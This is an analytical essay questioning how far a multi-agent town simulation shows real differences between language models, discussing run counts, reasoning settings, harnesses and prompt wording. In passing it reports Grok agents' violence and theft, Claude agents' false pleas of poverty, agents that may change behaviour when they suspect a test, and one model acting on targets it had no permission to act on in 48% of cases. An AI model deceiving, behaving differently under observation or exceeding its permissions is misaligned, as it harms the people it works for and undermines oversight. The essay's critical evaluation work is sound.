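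| Runs per model | Smallest two-sided *p*-value when every run of one model collapses and none of the other's does | Highest collapse rate still compatible with no collapse (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 26% |

Given its one published run, the Claude town's true collapse rate could be anything up to 95%. By the same reasoning, the Grok town's rate could be anything from 5% up to 100%, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. Even if the Claude town got through ten runs without a collapse, its true rate could still be about one in four. It would take 59 runs without a collapse to bring the upper bound below 5%.

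Comparing four models requires a stricter significance threshold, because four models make six pairs, and each pair is another chance to find a difference due to luck. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Five runs per model would just meet this threshold for a pair of models if every run of one scored higher than every run of the other.

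Counting crimes instead of collapses doesn't lower the smallest possible *p*-value if the test uses only the ranking of the runs. There are again 20 equally likely arrangements, so the *p*-value is still 0.10 even when all three of one model's totals are higher than all three of the other's. A test that uses the size of the gap can give a smaller *p*-value, but it has to assume how crime totals vary between runs, and that assumption is hard to check with only three runs per model.

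This doesn't mean that the difference between Claude's zero crimes and Gemini's 683 is likely to be due to chance. A *p*-value of 1 means that the test found no evidence of a difference, not that the models behave alike. If there were good reason to think that a town's crime total seldom changes by more than 50 between runs, a single pair of towns would be persuasive. So the strength of the evidence depends on how much the totals vary between runs, and Akkil and colleagues are the people who have seen that variation.

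### "Several times"

Akkil and colleagues published only one run per town, but they write that each town's overall behaviour stayed the same across its repeat runs, although the numbers varied. This is evidence against the least generous reading of the published figures, which is that Grok's agents had one unusually bad run. It also gives some support to the claim that the towns would differ in the same way if rerun, which the published runs alone can't support.

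How much it adds depends on what "several" means. If all three of three Grok towns collapsed and all three of three Claude towns survived, the *p*-value is 0.10. With five of each and the same split, it is 0.008, and the case for a repeatable difference is good. Neither the paper nor the post gives the number or says whether it was the same for every town.

The spread between runs is also missing. "Specific numerical values vary" would be accurate whether Gemini's crime total had ranged from 650 to 720 or from 200 to 1,500. In the first case, Gemini's total would be far above the Grok town's 183 in every run, but in the second, the two models' ranges might overlap. People remember exact numbers from the study, but without the spread they can't judge how far to rely on them.

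It is also unclear how similar runs had to be to count as consistent. If Akkil and colleagues relied on their outcome labels, very different runs could have qualified. The mixed town's label, "high-complexity mixed dynamics", applies when none of the other four fits cleanly, so two mixed towns with little in common could both receive it. The GPT-5-mini town's label was written for an intact population, so a run in which all ten agents survived could have had the same label as the published one, in which none did. Survival counts and crime totals for each run would be a much clearer measure of consistency.

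Finally, Akkil and colleagues do not explain how they picked the representative run. "Representative" suggests a typical run, but a run can be typical in its number of crimes and unusual in how many agents survived. The choice matters because a vivid run makes a better illustration. Suppose two models had the same range of outcomes and a team ran each three times. If the team showed the calmest town from one model beside the most violent town from the other, readers would see a clear difference between the models. Nothing suggests that Akkil and colleagues did this, but a rule fixed in advance, such as always showing the first run, would have ruled it out.

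Without run numbers, the post and the paper might be describing different runs when they disagree about crimes in the mixed town. The timing makes that less likely, since the post has crimes climbing steeply up to 8 April and the paper's classifier has its largest jump on the same date. The logs that the paper says will be released won't show how much the runs vary, because they cover only the representative runs. A short table listing the dates, survivors and crimes for every run of every town would help more.

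## Did the models run under comparable settings?

Even if every rerun of the Grok town collapsed, the cause could be the model's settings rather than its weights. In an appendix, Akkil and colleagues list the exact model names they requested: `claude-sonnet-4-6@default`, `gpt-5-mini`, `gemini-3-flash-preview` and `grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning`. Grok therefore ran with reasoning off. Each model used its vendor's default temperature and context limit.

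### Was Grok the only model that did not reason?

A model in reasoning mode writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the provider usually keeps most of that text private. Akkil and colleagues don't say whether Claude, Gemini and GPT-5-mini did this. All three belong to families that can. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), a study of cooperation games, classifies Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 as reasoning models. But some providers turn reasoning on by default and others only when the customer requests it, so we can't tell from a model's family whether it used reasoning mode in the simulated town. Billing records might show this, since providers generally charge for reasoning text.

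If the other three models did reason, the Grok town, which died out fastest, was also the only one whose model ran without reasoning. That could explain some events there, such as Anchor immediately returning a punch and Mira failing to recharge, but Grok's weights could explain them equally well. Grok's agents also had a way to deliberate, because the harness gives every agent a tool for thinking aloud.

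For the mixed town, the appendix lists the Grok agents' model as `grok-4-1-fast`, without "non-reasoning". This is probably just an abbreviation, since the same table drops "preview" from Gemini's name and "@default" from Claude's. But if the code used the shorter name, xAI's default determined whether the agents reasoned, so the Grok agents in the mixed town may have reasoned while those in the Grok town did not.

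One of the study's main findings is that violations made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the agents, but a change of reasoning mode between the towns could have produced some of the drop. One line of the configuration file would show whether the mode changed.

### What reasoning does to cooperation

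Some evidence from economic games suggests that a reasoning Grok might build a less peaceful town, not a more peaceful one. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot, and everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds whether or not they paid. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also lets players choose whether to join an institution whose members can pay to enforce cooperation. Reasoning models cooperated less in this version of the game, and their failures to cooperate were associated with reasoning about how to maximise their own payoff.

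Studies of simulated societies often compare different models. For example, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's o1, which reasons, with models such as GPT-4o, which does not, in six games of cooperation and punishment. Because o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training, the comparison can't isolate the effect of turning reasoning on.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) comes closer, because it tests the same models with and without explicit reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas with different lengths of history in the prompt, three times per set-up. Without reasoning, behaviour could be very unstable. In one dilemma, Meta's Llama 4 Scout cooperated 99.3% of the time with a history length of three and 0.0% with a length of five. With a length of 80, it averaged 66.6%, with a standard deviation across runs of 46.9 points, which is about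 what two runs of nearly full cooperation and one of almost none would produce. In another dilemma, also without reasoning, the same model almost always cooperated at every length.

Reasoning can therefore change both a model's average behaviour and how much that behaviour varies between runs. If Grok was the only model that did not reason, its town may have needed more reruns than the others to show how it usually turns out. The instability appeared without any change in the weights, although three runs per set-up are too few to measure the spread well and a dilemma with two choices is much simpler than a town.

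Differences between model families may also shrink when every model reasons. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects*, Claude cooperated 56.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4% and Gemini 52.3%, with ten runs per model in each condition. Model choice accounted for about 1.3% of the variance not explained by the other experimental factors (a partial eta squared of 0.013). The other player's strategy mattered far more, with models cooperating 91.2% of the time with generous players and 17.7% with extortionate ones. An earlier experiment in the study found a larger gap between models that did not reason, but those were different models, so reasoning may not explain the smaller gap.

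### One model in two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles provide the clearest measurement of how much a harness can affect results. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on them at six levels of reasoning effort, both in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and in a harness with OpenAI's context features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
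|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning-effort settings. When effort was equal, Astra scored higher in OpenAI's harness than in the standard one, by 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort, and more than 61 with reasoning off. The Next Web pointed out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. More reasoning didn't always help, and in the standard harness low effort scored worse than none.

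No one has published a test like this for a simulated town, but the same thing could happen there. Akkil and colleagues do not report whether the harness in Emergence World passes on a model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. If it doesn't, an agent that works out on Monday that it must recharge on Tuesday will lose that plan unless it writes the plan down. The loss would be greatest for a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning.

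### What else came with each model

Using every vendor's default temperature applies one rule to all the models, but it may give four different temperatures. Even at the same temperature, the models would not be equally random. In the earlier example, a model that scored a greeting two points above a punch threw a punch 12% of the time at a temperature of 1. A model with a gap of four points would do so 1.8% of the time, and would need a temperature of 2 to match the first. The gap comes from the model's weights, so a researcher may well not want to adjust the temperature to cancel it out. A higher default temperature would also make punches more common, but without any difference in the weights.

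A context limit affects which past events an agent can respond to. If an old theft no longer fits into the prompt, the victim has no reason to retaliate against the thief or to avoid the thief. Two models with different limits could therefore produce different feuds even if they would respond identically to the same text.

Akkil and colleagues call their models "cost-tier-matched" and say they chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants to save money. Three of the four models have those labels. The fourth, Claude Sonnet, is in the middle of Anthropic's range, above the cheaper Haiku, so the town without crimes or deaths ran on the model least like a budget version. A more capable model might keep track of 120 tools and a constitution more easily. But capability alone can't explain the crime figures, because all ten Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, and they committed 683 crimes.

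Price is only a rough guide to capability. The research organisation Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Flash at 150.7 on its capability index, with an uncertainty range of 146 to 158. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1, which is within that range.

The format of tool calls can put a model at a disadvantage unrelated to how it treats its neighbours. Agents in Emergence World must use tools for everything, including speech. They must call one tool at a time and finish each turn with a specific call that records their mood. The harness discards any ordinary text at the end. A model that tends to answer in prose, or to request several tools at once, could lose actions that another model would complete. Akkil and colleagues do not report the number of rejected calls for each model, which would show how often this happened.

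Failed requests may also handicap some models. The harness's three retries are enough for isolated faults. If each attempt failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail once in 10,000 requests. In an outage, however, the attempts fail together, and the agent's energy keeps falling while it waits. A slow model could also lose energy while waiting for responses, because the town runs in real time. The number of actions varied even for the same character on the same model. Kade, running on Claude, took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed town.

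Providers may also screen requests and replies with filters separate from the model's weights. If a filter blocked replies in which agents tried to set fire to buildings, the town would have fewer arsons, and readers would credit the model. Kade, a Claude agent, stole credits twice in the mixed town, so neither a filter nor the tool format made theft impossible for Claude agents, though a filter could still have blocked some attempts.

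Finally, a model's name may not identify one fixed set of weights. None of the four model names in Emergence World's appendix includes a date, unlike identifiers such as `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` in Epoch AI's table. A provider can change which weights an undated name refers to, and it can retire a model altogether. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that exact reproduction depends on the providers, and they plan to document the closest successor of any model that becomes unavailable.

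Successive versions of a model can differ greatly. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will act on targets it doesn't have permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI, which reported these figures itself, says that Sol ran without production safeguards but doesn't say whether Astra did too. If Astra ran with them, the difference could come from the safeguards as well as the model. In either case, a finding about "GPT" from one of these versions may not hold for the other.

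### Why did the GPT-5-mini agents die?

Fortune wrote that the GPT-5-mini agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". In their post, Akkil and colleagues had written only that the agents failed to take actions related to survival. Forgetting is one of several possible reasons for that failure.

The town's low crime count (two in seven days) is hard to read as restraint, because agents that do very little will also rarely steal. An agent shows restraint if it could steal and understands that stealing would help, but doesn't. GPT-5-mini was able to use the violent and criminal tools. In the mixed town, Horizon, an agent running on GPT-5-mini, committed one theft and three other violations, or 2.0% of its actions. That was a higher rate than any of the town's three Grok agents had, though it rests on only four acts.

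The log could separate the main explanations for the deaths:

| Explanation | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| Poor planning | Agents with enough credits, who had recharged before, did other things until their energy ran out |
| Misread rules | Agents low on energy used the wrong tool or noted a wrong rule in memory |
| Failed tool calls | The harness rejected attempts to recharge, or discarded plans that agents had written as ordinary text |
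| Caution | Agents refused to act, asked for permission, or kept reading and looking around |
| No income | Agents went home to recharge but had no credits left |
| Technical stoppage | Requests to the model failed for hours, and energy fell while no agent was acting |

The tools probably didn't fail completely, because at least three agents used each of about 25 standard tools, but the recharging tool may still not have worked for them.

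The prompt's wording makes a misreading somewhat plausible. It lists four needs and gives instructions for restoring knowledge, self-care and influence. For energy, it has only a warning in capital letters that the agent will die at zero. The need for credits appears further down, under currency. The self-care entry directs agents to go home and use a self-care tool, while recharging requires a different tool that also works only at home. An agent could easily go home, use the wrong tool and conclude that it had restored its energy. Agents on the other models had the same prompt, and everyone survived in two towns, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5-mini may have been worse at putting the scattered instructions together.

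The agents may also have lacked income, since they earn credits through grants that they award one another by vote. GPT-5-mini's agents cast no votes on town proposals. If they didn't vote for one another's work either, grants would have stopped, and even an agent that understood how to recharge could have run out of energy. Caution would also have been dangerous because, according to the prompt, passive observation drains energy faster.

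The paper's wording suggests that the GPT-5-mini town may have stopped for technical reasons. In a table of daily violations, Akkil and colleagues mark the end of the Grok town as "population collapse" but the end of the GPT-5-mini town as "cessation of activity". The difference may only be a choice of words, since they report elsewhere that all ten agents died. But agents that stopped because requests failed would also have died, and their deaths would not be evidence of how GPT-5-mini makes decisions.

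Caution would be a disposition. Poor planning and misreading would be limits of capability, at least in this harness. Failed calls could be either a weakness of the model or a fault in the software. Comparing the log with a correct course of action would help to tell these explanations apart. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the team wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, then had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models went wrong. In Emergence World, the survival strategy is just to keep some credits, go home before energy runs out and use the recharging tool. Someone could go through the log of the seven days and mark the first step each agent missed.

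A simple comprehension test could complement the log. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects* includes a harmony game, in which even a selfish player does best by cooperating. A player who doesn't cooperate there has probably misunderstood the game. The reasoning models cooperated 100% of the time, while the models without reasoning sometimes failed to cooperate. A comparable test for GPT-5-mini would put one agent, with low energy and plenty of credits, in an empty town. If it still failed to recharge, the way it treats its neighbours could not be the reason.

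### Identical settings or each model's best?

ARC Prize's shared, minimal harness is usually the better of its two for comparing weights, though it may suit one model better than another. Someone choosing a product will usually care more about how well each model performs with its developer's own features.

Emergence World ran every model in the same harness but left temperature and context settings at each vendor's defaults, and for Grok the team selected a version without reasoning. Testing with defaults is useful for learning what happens when a customer plugs in a model and changes nothing. But it is weak support for the README's slogan, "Different minds", because different defaults could produce different towns even if the minds were the same.

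The best settings are also harder to define for a simulated town than for a puzzle benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, where they are the ones that produce the highest score. A town has no agreed score, and the settings that keep the most agents alive may not lead to the fewest crimes. Anyone who tunes a model for a town first has to decide which outcomes count as good, and that decision could favour one model over another.

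Researchers can run each model under several configurations and report all the results, rather than choose a single best configuration. For Grok, they could start by running the same version with reasoning on and off. If the towns collapsed either way, the lack of reasoning could not explain the collapse. The second season would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the planned switch to a reasoning version of Grok 4.2 also changes the weights.

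## How much of the difference is a response to the prompt?

The prompt could help explain why the five towns in Emergence World ended differently, even though they all used the same prompt template. (The filled-in prompts differed slightly, because each one also names the model that the agent runs on.) Holding a prompt constant removes only the effects that are the same for every model. If an instruction to act boldly leads one model to propose laws and another to start fights, the difference between their towns depends on the instruction as well as on the model.

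### Two models and two prompts

In an invented example, researchers run models A and B many times under a plain prompt and under a provocative one, and record the percentage of agents that commit a crime.

| Invented figures | Plain prompt | Provocative prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Model B | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Average | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Model A looks 10 points safer under the plain prompt but 20 points more dangerous under the provocative one. Two teams that each used a different prompt would rank the models in opposite orders, even though each team gave both models the same instructions.

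Statisticians split each result in such a table into parts:

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = μ + *M*ᵢ + *P*ⱼ + (*MP*)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall mean, *M*ᵢ is the average effect of model *i*, *P*ⱼ is the average effect of prompt *j*, (*MP*)ᵢⱼ is the interaction between the two, and εᵢⱼₖ is random variation in run *k*. In the example, μ is 20%. Model A averages 22.5%, so its effect is +2.5 points. The plain prompt averages 10%, so its effect is −10 points. Without an interaction, model A would offend at 20 + 2.5 − 10 = 12.5% under the plain prompt. Its actual rate is 5%, so the interaction is −7.5 points. Model A's interaction with the provocative prompt is +7.5 points, and model B's interactions have the opposite signs.

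A comparison of A and B under a single prompt *j* therefore measures

(*M*_A − *M*_B) + [(*MP*)_Aⱼ − (*MP*)_Bⱼ]

The difference in average effects is 5 points. The interaction adds −15 points under the plain prompt and +15 under the provocative one, which gives the observed gaps of −10 and +20. More runs under the same prompt would measure the gap under that prompt more precisely, but they could not separate the difference in average effects from the interaction.

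Some interactions disappear when changes are measured as ratios instead of percentage points. If provocation raised one model's rate from 2% to 4% and another's from 10% to 20%, the increases would be 2 and 10 percentage points, but both rates would have doubled. A reversal like the one in the table remains whatever the units, because 5 is less than 15 and 40 is more than 20 on any scale.

### What the prompt in Emergence World asks for

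Akkil and colleagues publish the template and the ten role texts in an appendix. Influence is one of the agents' four needs, and the template's ways to restore it include successful proposals, good blog posts and asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". The template lists punching and intimidating before kissing, flirting and hugging. The next sentence is a warning that physical violence is criminal. Theft is listed under currency, next to the normal ways of earning and spending credits, with instructions for using the tool and a warning that stealing is illegal, risky and bad for relationships.

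A later part of the template, headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", tells agents that empty talk and passive observation cost them energy and influence. It recommends hugs, kisses and flirting as more memorable than words, but doesn't mention punches. The description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme criminal act, but tells the agent to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could read that as a prohibition on arson or as guidance on how to play such a character.

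Some of the role texts go further. Anchor's title is conflict mediator, but it is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and its listed methods include physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is supposed to turn information into leverage and take what it can, and Flora to use its resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Lovely, the community anchor, has the much gentler job of preserving the town's history and asking whether a plan is a good idea.

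Akkil and colleagues write that every agent received explicit rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The published prompt and tool descriptions prohibit only the first three. The constitution's five founding articles prohibit none of these acts, though they do require activity and treat stagnation as a breach of the social contract. In their scorecard, Akkil and colleagues themselves define deception as conduct that breaks no explicit rule. The punches in the Grok town therefore violated the published instructions, but the false pleas of poverty in the Claude town did not.

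### Lack of restraint or loyalty to the role?

The Grok town's crimes may show that the model lacks restraint. Its agents attacked and robbed one another despite warnings in the prompt and tool descriptions, while Claude's agents committed no crimes under the same warnings.

But Grok's agents may also have been playing their roles as written, and at least two of them had not lost track of their instructions. In Anchor's role text, complacency is the enemy, and when Anchor hit Blackbox on the first evening, its message included "punch the complacency out!" Flora's role is to track who is stagnating and to push for taxes and penalties, which fits its threat to Anchor about tax evaders and stagnant pitches.

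Claude's agents followed their roles too. On the first day, Flora proposed the tax on inactivity, and Anchor proposed the rule that public research claims must be testable. Flora's role led to a bill in Claude's town and a theft in Grok's. The role text asks for taxes but never for theft, so it can't explain the theft by itself. Anchor's behavior is harder to attribute, because its text does ask for physical confrontations. Claude's Anchor was never violent, while Grok's Anchor disregarded the ban on violence. Since the prompt included both the ban and the request for confrontations, the two models may have given priority to different sentences in it.

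Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model rather than the role. Their example is Kade, the risk researcher, which committed violations in 3.6% of its actions on Grok in the Grok town but in only 0.07% on Claude in the mixed town. However, Kade's neighbours changed along with its model. The mixed town's three Gemini agents also had different rates: 7.8% for Flora, 3.1% for Mira and 0.6% for Anchor. The model can't explain these differences, since all three agents shared it. A simple reading of the role texts doesn't predict them either, because Anchor's role most openly invited confrontation, yet Anchor had the lowest rate. With only one agent in each role, some of the variation may be due to chance.

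Akkil and colleagues could learn more from logs they already have. In the four single-model towns, every role ran once on every model, which gives 40 crime rates, but they have published only a few. The full set would show whether Flora offends more than Lovely on every model or only on some.

A more direct test would be to edit the prompt so that Anchor's text tells it to calm disputes and the entry on influence no longer lists punching. If Grok's agents then stopped fighting, the fights in the published run were at least partly a response to the original wording. If they fought just as much, the explanation from roles would be much weaker. Even if the fighting stopped, the models would still differ, because Claude's agents kept the peace under the original wording. That difference matters to a company whose own prompts may contain careless or conflicting instructions.

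### Changing one thing at a time

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports edits of this kind in simpler simulations. The study used SILICA, a test system that covers several kinds of economic and social games, for 9,115 runs with twelve openly available models. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose ten times whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the naming game, 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to settle on one name from a list of ten.

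With few exceptions, each model played these repeated games 30 times with a baseline prompt and 10 times after each change. Every change altered a single factor. Some affected only presentation, such as describing an agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence. Others affected content, such as making the persona selfish or telling the agent to reason step by step. Changes of content moved behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons (50%), and changes of presentation did so in 8 of 71 (11%). These are some of the largest effects:

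| Change | Kind | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two actions swap places in the list | Presentation | Qwen3-14B | Cooperation fell by 58 points |
| The two actions swap places in the list | Presentation | Llama-3.1 | Cooperation fell by 40 points |
| Persona in a table instead of a sentence | Presentation | Phi-3 | Runs that settled on a name fell from 90% to none |
| Selfish persona | Content | Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B | Cooperation fell from 100% to zero |
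| Selfish persona | Content | Llama-3.1 | Runs that settled on a name rose from none to 100% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | Content | Qwen3-8B | Cooperation fell by 99 points |

Bin Tareaf considers sensitivity to a prompt's content defensible and sensitivity to its presentation a fault. An agent that cooperates less when its persona is selfish is following its instructions, whereas the order in which two actions are listed gives it no information about the game. By this standard, the role texts in Emergence World are content, so a strong response to them is not a malfunction. The placement of punching first in the list of physical interactions is presentation. SILICA's results suggest that such details usually have little effect, though they can have a very large one on a particular model.

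The effect of the prompt also depended on the model. With the baseline prompt, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both cooperated 100% of the time, so a researcher who tried only that prompt would have found no difference between them. A selfish persona reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation to zero, but no change to the prompt's content moved Qwen2.5-14B's average by more than nine points.

The 50% and 11% only approximate how often prompts matter. With ten runs after each change, the tests could miss moderate effects. But Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run had the same result before and after the change, because the tests need some variation in the results. Counting those cases, where the change had no visible effect, would lower both percentages. The models were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models may be less affected by prompt changes.

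Bin Tareaf uses the experiments to grade claims about simulated societies. A claim is exploratory if it holds at baseline in at least one model. It is robust if its direction also holds in at least 80% of the prompt variations in at least three model families, and if altered payoffs don't reverse it. To be transferable, it must also match human data and come about in a similar way. Only one finding, that agents settle on a shared name, was robust, and none was transferable. The analysis plan that Bin Tareaf deposited before the runs did not include these grades, and the 80% threshold is a matter of judgement.

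A comparison between models needs to hold when the prompt changes, though it doesn't need to match human data. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) similarly asks researchers to list which design choices they varied and which they did not. For the published comparison in Emergence World, the unvaried choices would include the whole template and all ten roles.

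### Dividing up the variance

Counts of significant changes don't tell us how much a prompt matters compared with the model or with chance. To measure that, researchers divide up the variance of the results. In a balanced experiment, it is the sum of the variances of the parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(*M*) + Var(*P*) + Var(*MP*) + Var(ε)

Each factor's share is its variance divided by the total variance. In the invented example, if we leave out chance, the model contributes 2.5² = 6.25, the prompt 10² = 100 and the interaction 7.5² = 56.25. Their shares are 3.8%, 61.5% and 34.6%.

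To separate the interaction between model and prompt from chance, researchers need at least two runs of every model under every prompt. With only one, they can't tell an unlucky run from a reaction specific to that model and prompt. Chance can also inflate the share of the difference attributed to the prompt, and *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects test scores, treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound.

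Published estimates of the share of the difference due to the prompt vary widely. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) scores answers for originality and fluency (the number of ideas). In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, either no persona or one with low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms. Each model described a working day and filled in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the descriptions without seeing the personas.

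| Study | Outcome | Model | Prompt | Persona | Chance or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability* | Originality | 40.9% | 36.4% | not varied | 10.6% |
| *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability* | Fluency | 51.3% | 4.2% | not varied | 33.7% |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | ADHD, self-rated | 0.3% | 0.5% | 92.3% | 6.8% |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | ADHD, rated by others | 2.6% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 7.2% |

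For originality, the missing 12.1% is the interaction between model and prompt. The choice of model appears to matter most in the creative tasks and hardly at all with the ADHD personas. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the share of variance a model explains depends on the experiment. One reason is that experiments measure different outcomes. Even within the creative tasks, the prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in fluency.

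The range of conditions matters even more. Suppose the researchers in the invented example replaced the provocative prompt with a mild rewording of the plain one, under which model A offends at 6% and model B at 16%. The model's share would rise from 3.8% to 99%, even though neither model changed.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used a very wide range of personas. The average self-rating rose from 1.2 for personas with low ADHD symptoms to 29.0 for those with high symptoms, so the ADHD questionnaire was bound to measure mostly the symptoms specified in the prompts. They say the large share explained by persona confirms that the personas worked as intended. They base their claim that agents are stable on the small share left unexplained.

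Among moderate personas alone, the version of the prompt accounts for about 40% of the variance in self-ratings, compared with 0.5% in the full experiment. Three versions that the researchers intended to be equivalent produced average self-ratings of 15.1, 19.3 and 21.1, which have a variance of about 6.3. Self-ratings across all moderate personas have a standard deviation of 3.99, and so a variance of 15.9. Models also differed, with outside ratings of moderate personas averaging 10.0 for Claude and 18.6 for GPT 5.1.

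The prompt version that described symptoms with numbers produced the lowest self-ratings for moderate personas but the highest for severe ones, so its effects partly cancelled out in the small overall share for prompts. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' equation has no interaction terms, so if a model responds unusually to a particular persona or wording, that difference is counted in the unexplained remainder.

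A persona can also have a large effect in one comparison and a small one in another. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) varies both an agent's persona and the story around its task. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in how often agents read, talked and tested things as the persona did. Yet within a single story, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. Every town in Emergence World had the same ten roles, so comparing whole towns can't show how much the roles contributed, even if they mattered a great deal inside each town.

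A small share of the variance can also make an effect look smaller than it is, because variance squares the differences. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to people who grow attached to them, the choice among four characters accounted for only 3.1% of the variance left after the main experimental factors. But the standard deviation between characters was about 20% of the residual standard deviation. The researchers had decided in advance to call the effect negligible only if that figure was below 15%, so they did not call it negligible.

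### When rewording moves a model more than models differ

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compare the effects of wording and chance directly with the differences between models. They gave twelve models ten questions from an international survey of values, with 30 versions of the instructions and, separately, ten random seeds. One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also ran the Claude town. For each model and question, they calculated

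(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

where the σs are the standard deviations of answers across seeds, across wordings and between the models' averages. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), which means that wording and chance moved one model's answer by more than the models typically differed.

Tone affected some models far more than others. The survey's answers can be plotted on a two-dimensional map of the world's cultures, and a friendlier or more combative tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed less than most models' overall, but when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it answered 25 of 29 rewordings differently from the original question.

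The 42% depends partly on how Nguyen and Ahmad define the ratio. They add the two standard deviations, which gives a higher figure than the usual formula for independent sources of noise. The ratio also applies to a single answer, and averaging over many wordings would make a model's position more certain. A more varied set of models would increase the denominator and lower the ratio.

Nguyen and Ahmad also question an explanation based on training. An earlier study found that GPT models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and attributed this to their training data. In the new study, all ten models that could be placed on the map leaned towards self-expressive values, including three Qwen models from China. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, could not be placed because it refused to answer at least one question. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the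 survey itself produces some of the resemblance. But they asked every question in English, and the Qwen models may have learned from a lot of English text, so the shared leaning could still come from training.

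## Are the agents responding to the situation or to something they recognise?

A prompt can also affect an agent by resembling something in the model's training text. An agent may recognise a famous experiment and repeat its published result. It may suspect it is being tested and change its behaviour. Or it may read the name of its own model and act according to that model's reputation. If Claude does any of these things more readily than Grok, their towns may differ, and readers could easily mistake this for a difference in values.

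### A game with a known ending

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. A responder that only wants points should accept any offer, but people often refuse offers below about a third. A language model that refuses 25 points may be applying a standard of fairness, or it may be reproducing a result that appears many times in its training text.

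Bin Tareaf tried to separate these explanations in SILICA by changing the payoffs. In the altered game, a responder that refuses gets 40 points, so it should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above. SILICA's other games have altered versions too. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating is the best choice in every round.

The human result and the new incentive disagree only about offers between about 30 and 40. Each model played both sides of the game, and most never offered themselves an amount in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responders a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games at each. The main patterns were:

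| Response to the fixed offers | Models |
|---|---|
| Refused up to 37 and accepted from 40 when refusing paid 40 | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rose when refusing paid 40 | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold fell when refusing paid 40 | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| Threshold appeared only when refusing paid 40, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No clear threshold when refusing paid 40 | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |
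| Refused nearly everything in the ordinary game | Qwen1.5, Gemma-2 |

Bin Tareaf counts only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, as having the threshold that the incentive required. It was also the only one trained to reason. The count may be slightly strict, because Qwen2.5-7B's threshold moved to 40, an offer at which accepting and refusing pay the same.

Qwen3-32B looks most like a model repeating a known result. Its threshold for accepting offers in the altered game was close to the human one, so it accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have paid 40. It also cooperated in the first nine rounds of the altered prisoner's dilemma, then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, but defecting had no advantage in the altered version.

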